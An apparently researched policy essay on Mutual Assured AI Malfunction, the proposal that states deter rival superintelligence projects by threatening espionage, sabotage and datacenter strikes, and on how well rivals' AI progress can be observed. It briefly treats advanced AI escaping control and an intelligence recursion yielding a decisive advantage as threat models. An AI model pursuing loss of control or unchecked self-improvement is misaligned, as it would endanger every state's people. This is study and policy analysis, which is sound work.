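# Observing Rival AI Projects under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

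## The proposal to deter superintelligence projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for how states competing in artificial intelligence could deter one another. The idea is that a state will hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, if it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security published that March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without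 suffering a devastating one in return.

To carry out such a threat, a state must know that the project exists, and it will time an attack badly if it misjudges the project's progress. Observability here means how accurately and quickly one state can learn the capabilities and direction of another's AI project. It is far from obvious whether greater observability would make attacks more or less frequent.

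### Why a state would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state whose rival is nearing superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that others can no longer resist it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how other governments might view an American lead, adds to the definition that the holder could sustain its position indefinitely. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize pace more than any one weapon. They argue that a state with far better AI could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence.

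If the rival loses control of its AI system, the system threatens every state, including the rival's allies. Survival is at stake whether the rival keeps control or loses it, so a government has a reason to interfere without first deciding which is more likely. Even a government that completely trusted the rival's intentions would still face the danger that the rival could lose control.

Promises of good behavior do little about the first. A state that expects to become unassailable has trouble committing itself to future restraint, which scholars of war call a commitment problem. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) considers one possible remedy, in which the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would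 constrain itself that much.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about how large a lead one state could gain. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) points out that progress may stay gradual enough that no state pulls far ahead, and that a trailing state may steal what it cannot build. Nuclear forces might also survive anything an early superintelligence could do to them. But deterrence depends on what states believe, and *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges that foreign governments might be extremely worried about a decisive advantage even though it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible.

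### Intelligence recursion

In the proposal, the main way a modest lead could become an overwhelming one is through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. This differs from using AI to assist human researchers, which is already routine. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine making 10,000 copies of an AI system that equals a leading human researcher and running each at 100 times human pace, which would produce a million researcher-years of work every year. The argument requires far less than a millionfold gain, since even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

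At ten times the old pace of research, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. This is why "Superintelligence Strategy" treats an intelligence recursion as the main red line, the activity that should trigger a response, although critics dispute whether anyone could tell when one had begun.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to respond to a rival's AI project in escalating steps. The lowest step is espionage, by which intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building. The next steps are covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks to disrupt the project, and physical strikes on datacenters. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks", and say that they expect states to consider such attacks but are not advocating them.

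Unlike the other steps on the escalation ladder, espionage damages nothing, but a state needs it to decide whether to escalate and what to target. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that starting with limited interference signals to a rival how alarmed other states are and that worse may follow. Delaney adds that it leaves time to negotiate. The signal works only if the rival interprets it correctly, and a rival could mistake covert sabotage for an accident.

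Delaney thinks each further step is much less likely than the one below it. Attacking datacenters now has a wartime precedent. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency said instead that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately because such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) described the attack as apparently the first deliberate air strike on datacenters in a conflict. The episode shows that a government will treat datacenters as targets, but it is weak evidence that China or the United States would bomb the other's in peacetime, because these were commercial facilities in states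 without nuclear weapons and the war had already begun.

### How the proposal differs from nuclear deterrence

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, classes MAIM as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The mechanism is nearly the reverse, because a state under MAD retaliates if the other side attacks, whereas under MAIM it acts before the threat matures. Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and say that their case rests on AI's particular features.

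A formal model helps to explain why waiting would not work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the choice facing a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of acting at all. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

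πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so that V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

V* is the smallest prize that would justify the attack. With invented figures of D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize of at least 102. If the chance falls to one in ten, the prize must be at least 910. An arsenal that can survive attack therefore makes a first strike very hard to justify.

In the same model, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is left with almost nothing and no credible second strike. The winner's total dominance is an assumption of the model, not a finding. If it holds, retaliation comes too late to restrain anyone, so any restraint must come from interference before a rival reaches AGI. That requires being able to tell when the rival is close.

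Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM either lacks them or may lack them.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Development is gradual, with no equivalent event |
| Visibility | States see an attack coming in time to react | States may hide projects, or misjudge open ones |
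| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker conceal its identity |
| Surviving means of response | Enough weapons outlast a first strike | Unclear |
| Effective response | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | A state may rebuild or move a damaged project |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads stay inert until someone launches them | Advanced AI might escape control |
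| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the system works | Few governments yet think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. A threat to disable a project can deter even if nobody could later prove who carried it out, and it does not depend on forces surviving an earlier attack. The reply succeeds on those two rows. It does not help with visibility or the odds that an attack works, where MAIM is more demanding than MAD. An AI project has to be watched and interpreted for months or years, whereas a missile launch is obvious when it happens.

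The proposal's defenders usually speak of "preemption", a word that strategists use more narrowly. A preemptive attack is made because a rival seems about to act, and the standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is made when no assault is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The strategist Colin Gray distinguished sharply between the two in a monograph whose foreword describes preemption as uncontroversial and prevention as controversial. By this standard most maiming attacks would be preventive, and so would American action against Iran's nuclear program, which Hendrycks and Khoja offer as an analogy. They maintain that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence would amount to an imminent threat. That might be fair late in an intelligence recursion but would be a stretch a year before one, and an outside government may not know which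 situation it is in.

Deterrence can also work either by punishing an adversary after it acts or by denial. Denial, as Swan explains in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, means persuading the adversary that the attempt will probably fail, which is how a locked car deters thieves. MAIM relies mostly on denial, since sabotage takes away the project the racing state hoped to win with. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, objected that a state that gives up its project voluntarily loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer, which must divert resources to protecting its project and, in doing so, reveals what it intends. A state can also use denial against saboteurs, since hardening its datacenters well enough may convince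 rivals that a maiming attack is pointless.

### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims about MAIM. The first is that MAIM already describes the world: large AI projects are vulnerable, capable states can spy on them and disrupt them, and those states will do so if frightened enough. The second is that governments should maintain this condition because the alternatives are worse. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the two claims.

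A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that it could have been clearer, and distinguished its description of the present from its recommendation for the future. In the reader's account, states can cripple one another's projects today because frontier development needs huge amounts of concentrated computing power, and they should preserve that mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses that might have weakened deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja call the unmanaged version "unstructured preemption" and want to replace it with agreed expectations about escalation, greater transparency and, in stronger forms, inspection. They hope that this arrangement will hold for some years, until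 states can move to something more verifiably stable.

An analyst might accept MAIM's description of sabotage as likely but reject its advice, and conclude that the United States should make its projects harder to attack. Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, later wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* with Frelinger (2026). The paper instead recommends making the AI ecosystem resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

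### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates the probability of the descriptive claim from three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack. The first is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70%, because progress has to be fast enough to produce a commanding lead but slow enough for China to notice, and many influential people in China doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all. The second is that China will then take maiming actions, defined as those that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney gives this about 60%, because the strategic logic looks strong but starting such a campaign may be psychologically and institutionally hard. The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war, which Delaney also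 puts at about 60%. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25%.

This estimate is one analyst's judgment, and the product would be about 51% if each premise were 80% likely but below 13% if each were 50% likely. The figure is also not quite the probability that deterrence works. If the threat were so persuasive that China never had to carry it out, the second premise would fail as Delaney defines it, even though the proposal would have achieved its aim.

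The most serious of the other doubts is whether the threat is credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that maiming attacks can themselves be deterred. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and say a missile strike on a datacenter would be even more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could plainly see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

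### Two hypotheses about visibility

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that the stability of such a regime depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how easily they can sabotage it, and how long a state would need to break out in secret. They think visibility is probably high while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Jason Ross Arnold is more doubtful. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, he argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

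Under both positions, a stable regime needs visibility. On the first hypothesis, visibility prevents surprise and false alarms. Governments have less reason to attack on a rumor when they can see a rival's project, and less hope of winning a secret race when they know others are watching. If so, the dangerous periods should be those when states know least about each other's projects.

The exception that Rendall and colleagues allow suggests a second hypothesis, that visibility helps a rival decide when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney mention a strategy based on the same idea, in which the United States deliberately obscures its progress so that an enemy cannot judge where or how to attack. Under this hypothesis, good information would still correct false alarms, but it would also confirm true ones, so attacks would be expected soon after a lead becomes unmistakable.

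## What one state can learn about another's AI project

Both hypotheses depend on how much a government can find out about a rival's AI project. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended. They classify preparing cyberattacks on datacenters as technical, but surveilling rival AI projects as wicked.

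A state can count a rival's hardware fairly easily, but it is much harder to learn how capable the rival's best model is or whether AI has taken over the rival's research. Every indicator also has a detection lag, the time between a change in the rival's project and others learning of it.

### Chip supply

Frontier AI depends on specialized chips from a small number of companies, so an analyst can start with those companies' sales. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100 processor. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used financial reports and analysts' estimates to calculate that the world's stock of AI chips exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents.

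Supply figures are most useful for setting upper limits on what a rival can produce. Huawei's output of AI chips, for example, depends on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Outside estimates can easily miss smuggling, but even an error that large would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

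An upper bound on chip supply does not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a measure such as requiring sellers to identify their customers. In the AI Frontiers commentary, Arnold imagines Washington mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a push toward superintelligence when Beijing was preparing a national cloud service.

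An analyst might learn of new chips at roughly the time they start running. Companies report sales after making them, but buyers also need time to install the chips, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use.

### Datacenters and their power

Large datacenters are harder to hide than chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because analysts cannot rely on permits and company publications alone.

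Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find a data center through announcements, news, social media posts or imagery. They study commercial satellite pictures alongside any permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate the site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially informative, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat that the site has to remove.

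Epoch AI's public database of frontier data centers began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI is a small research group using public sources, so a major intelligence agency can presumably do better.

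The weak step is converting power to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, and its *Google Omaha* page describes an American site that Google is expanding. The table compares these two with the site in New Carlisle, the largest known by power, and Colossus 2, the largest known by computing capacity. The last column divides computing capacity by power.

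| Site | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX), Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Google Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

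A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. At Omaha, Epoch AI expects power to rise by two thirds and computing capacity to rise four and a half times. An observer who could see only the cooling equipment would miss most of the increase in computing capacity.

It is also easier to find out who owns a datacenter than who uses it or for what. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Such a datacenter can run experiments, train models or serve customers, and photographs of its roof rarely show which it is doing.

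The great advantage of satellite imagery is early notice of new computing capacity. The largest sites take under two years to go from empty land to operation, and satellites can follow the construction throughout. But a model can improve a great deal inside a finished building without any change visible from above.

### Why hardware predicts capability poorly

Arnold calls computing power, chips and datacenters the "big three" and thinks MAIM relies on them too heavily. Arnold proposes a "second big three" of new algorithms, new model architectures and methods that learn more from less data, none of which a satellite can photograph.

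The main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for frontier models, which it credited partly to better algorithms. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence community had not done enough research to give a warning. The officials' surprise is indirect evidence of this, since an agency can issue a warning that officials never read. The developers' surprise is harder to dismiss, because they understood the technology and had a commercial reason to follow a competitor.

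Stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes Kaplan as concluding that training compute no longer indicates a model's capabilities well enough.

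The disclosure gives a rare chance to check outsiders' estimates. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate of the hardware behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. In March 2025, Willison (2025) published a similar correction from Anthropic, which said that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10²⁶ model. Outsiders could use both products and see their prices, so they had more information than a government would have about a secret project.

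A simple formula shows why such errors matter. Let C be the computing power that a project has and A the efficiency of its algorithms. Its effective computing power is then

E = C × A.

Chip counts and satellite images can help a state estimate a rival's computing power (C), but not its algorithmic efficiency (A). Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of Horinger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a team at Horinger would need an algorithmic lead of nearly two and a half years to match Colossus 2, since 3^2.4 is about 14. A lead that long would be remarkable today. But if an intelligence recursion sped up algorithmic research tenfold, the team could gain as much in about three months, without any new buildings.

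The threefold rate is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates of the yearly gain ranging from about 1.1 times to 300 times. The smaller project might also benefit less from each discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates efficiency gains to the 2025 frontier and attributes 91% of them to two innovations whose benefits depend strongly on scale. These were the move to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If gains usually work this way, the project with the most chips benefits most from better algorithms.

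Hardware also limits how many ideas a laboratory can test. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for research. In this model, doubling K alone would speed up progress by about 37%. Kaplan also says that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A rival's hardware is probably a poor guide to what it has already built, but a better guide to how fast it can continue.

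### Released models and publications

A released model is good evidence of capability because anyone can test it. If the developer also publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), foreign researchers can run and examine the model on their own machines. Even then, they learn only what the developer could do some time ago.

Kaplan's charts allow an estimate of the delay at Anthropic. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, scored 179.4. Unreleased models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3. A rival who judged Anthropic by its products in early December was therefore at least two months behind. That may be tolerable at the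 current pace, but the same delay would hide far more progress during an intelligence recursion.

OpenAI also has a stronger model than any it has released. The company has published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732, according to 机器之心, compared with 0.761 for the public GPT-6.2 Astra. Even Anthropic, a close competitor, had no capabilities score for the unreleased model and so could not place it on the index. A government project might have revealed nothing, since OpenAI published its figures by choice.

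Released models are also an uncertain guide to the pace of progress. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had set a new, faster trend. But Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Publications are one of the few open sources on algorithms, but developers decide what goes into them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that the internal training results he published in November 2026 gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, a laboratory that stops publishing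 has not necessarily joined a secret state program.

### Staff movements and inside information

Hendrycks and colleagues list the professional activities of AI scientists among the things states can watch, and Arnold would add talent and energy to the indicators. A government might notice that several specialists in one field had joined the same company or stopped attending conferences. It could learn this within weeks but would have to guess why, and researchers change jobs for many ordinary reasons. The signal should also weaken as AI systems do more of the research. A laboratory that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher does not need to recruit many people, so an intelligence recursion might barely show up in hiring.

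A state comes closest to answering the important questions when it has inside information, some of which leaks without any spying. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses the company's computing infrastructure, its training methods and the performance of Huawei's systems. To judge the founder's statements, the analysts had to compare them with technical papers and supply-chain data.

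A spy looking for an intelligence recursion would want to know how much of the research was being done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that figure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic has released a snapshot of all three measures. Few outsiders could estimate any of them independently.

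Stolen data on pretraining loss can also mislead. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and work as an assistant, so it doesn't reflect what the model gains at that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 compared with 0.902), so a spy with only these figures would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher. On Anthropic's capabilities index, however, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one.

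Specialists with the same data can disagree about what it means. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Measures of capability showed no matching acceleration, and Radar Digital reports that researchers have no agreed explanation. An intelligence agency that stole the same data would have the same difficulty interpreting it, probably with less expertise and more pressure to reach an answer.

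### What Washington and Beijing can each see

In August 2025 Arnold thought that China might find it easier to observe American AI projects than the reverse. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, many of them across several sites, as were companies in allied countries, such as France's Mistral. Chinese intelligence therefore had a lot to watch, but also many ways to gain access. Arnold called security "shockingly lax" even at the largest laboratories, but saw some signs of improvement.

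China can also learn a lot about American projects without spying. Epoch AI drew on regulatory filings for its estimate of Google's Omaha site, but lists none among its sources for Horinger. American companies also publish information about themselves, and 机器之心 published Kaplan's figures within hours.

The United States has different advantages. It can estimate the limits of China's chip supply, as the Huawei calculation shows, and test the many models that Chinese companies release with open weights. Recruiting sources inside those companies is harder. Arnold points out that the companies have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and that Chinese counterintelligence faces few restrictions on watching its own citizens. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor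 computing power without the other side's cooperation.

Open-weight releases provide less assurance than they seem to, because they show only the minimum that a Chinese company can do, and only while it keeps publishing. A project that sought sole control of superintelligence would have strong reason to stop publishing. Outsiders would notice that the releases had stopped but might not know whether the motive was strategic or commercial.

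Decentralized development makes monitoring harder for both sides, because an intelligence service that has penetrated one laboratory may miss a breakthrough at another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification tools to help if development eventually no longer needs hardware to be so concentrated. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and may arrive only after a project has passed a critical threshold.

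In the case Delaney analyzes, the United States leads and China decides whether to interfere. MAIM then depends most on China's ability to observe American projects, which are easier to observe than Chinese ones. The more dangerous gap in visibility would arise if a Chinese project overtook its American competitors without releasing anything, especially if it did so through better algorithms.

### Whether anyone would notice the threshold

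Iskander Rehman, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that even a well-informed government might not recognize superintelligence when it arrived. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted that the US monopoly had ended until they saw corroborating intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent detection method for superintelligence, and thinks that neither side is likely to know exactly when a self-improvement loop has begun. Governments might be slow to recognize superintelligence, particularly if it did not resemble human intelligence.

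Rehman argues persuasively that there is no single unmistakable sign. MAIM does not strictly need one, since states could act on a range of evidence before superintelligence existed. But an intelligence recursion, the proposal's main red line, would be most visible in records of who or what was doing the research, and those records are inside the laboratory. A government that acts further ahead of the threshold needs less precision but runs a greater risk of attacking a harmless project.

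The ratings below are rough judgments about how well each indicator reveals a rival's capabilities, as opposed to the size of its hardware.

| Indicator | Accuracy | Timeliness | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Low: gives a ceiling, but not the use | Medium: known at about the time chips start running | Medium: smuggling and intermediaries can hide purchases |
| Datacenters and power | Low: good on size, poor on algorithms | High for new capacity, often a year or more ahead | Low for a large site's existence, high for its purpose |
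| Released models | High, but only as a minimum | Low: about two months or more behind | Low for exaggerating strength, high for concealing it |
| Publications | Medium: can reveal algorithms, but selectively | Low: the developer chooses the date | High: authors can omit or exaggerate results |
| Staff movements | Low: the reasons are usually unclear | Medium: weeks or months | Medium: a state can disguise jobs and affiliations |
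| Inside information | Potentially high, but hard to interpret | High with continuous access, otherwise unpredictable | Medium: a rival can plant false documents |

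## Deciding when a rival project justifies an attack

A government that has gathered chip counts, satellite images and stolen documents still has to decide which activity would justify an attack, and how sure it must be that the rival has begun. MAIM's critics think the proposal defines the forbidden activity too loosely for anyone to enforce a ban on it. How much certainty a government needs depends heavily on how much it thinks it could lose.

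### What a red line has to do

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The conditions draw partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, one of MAIM's critics at RAND.

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
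4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, but there is little doubt that an invasion would be the trigger, and the fleet would be hard to miss.

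An intelligence recursion, MAIM's main red line, is much less distinct. Abecassis also has doubts about the threat, since sabotage may only delay a project, and delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning. But the essay treats the lack of clear lines that states can monitor as the proposal's major fault. Even a state with a fully credible threat would need to know when to carry it out.

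### Gradual progress and a late line

In territorial disputes, "salami slicing" means taking a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth fighting over. Abecassis expects the same difficulty with AI research. AI speeds up researchers gradually with each new model, so there may be no particular week in which a company passes from assisted to autonomous research. The company might automate its work step by step because each step saves time, without trying to evade anything.

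A government could instead set the threshold earlier, at models capable of running an intelligence recursion, whether or not anyone has started one. Abecassis sees several problems with this. Capabilities tend to advance together, so a model that a company trains to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities can also grow considerably after initial training if developers train it further or give it software that lets it work as an agent. A foreign government would have to track all of this from a distance.

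If the line stays at the recursion itself, it comes very late, because the AI agents that write a company's software one month could be designing their successors the next. Abecassis calls this a short "breakout" distance between acceptable use and a decisive strategic advantage, and thinks no state could realistically monitor closely enough or respond fast enough.

Inspection would make monitoring easier, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could obtain it by threatening maiming attacks. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack at the start of a recursion unless it can tell when one starts, and for that it needs the inspectors. Abecassis also considers threatening other things, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in, but calls this seemingly unprecedented and points out that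 states have reason to resist blackmail.

### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that some threats are too vague, and that a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" would do little to shape a rival's expectations. They want states to begin with a rough line, keep discussing how each would respond to specific developments, and use limited sabotage as a warning if the discussions fail.

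An attack on a power grid is only partly comparable to an intelligence recursion. Everyone notices a blackout, so the uncertainty is about how much damage the victim will tolerate. With an intelligence recursion, the two governments might also disagree about whether anything has happened. Dialogue helps a rival that wants to avoid provoking an attack, because it can ask what would provoke one, but it helps much less when a government suspects the rival is lying.

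Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. They think the transparency measures they propose could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins if this timeline proves too optimistic.

They do not address the circularity objection directly, but their essay suggests an answer. They count a rival's refusal of transparency, like the hardening of its project, as a sign of its intentions, so a state could threaten to act if the rival refuses inspection, a refusal it can observe. That avoids the circularity, but refusal, like commercial secrecy in general, is weak evidence of a bid for dominance.

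### Applying the line in 2026

Evidence from 2026 shows how hard the recursion line would be to apply. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

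Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that models outgrow the tests. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of analysis as models completed more of its tasks. Correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is more than four months of progress, so an observer could estimate a rival's rate of progress correctly and still misjudge its current level by that much.

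It is also difficult to judge from a rival's time horizon how much further it has to go. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This matters for the red line because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and a fully autonomous system would have to do it.

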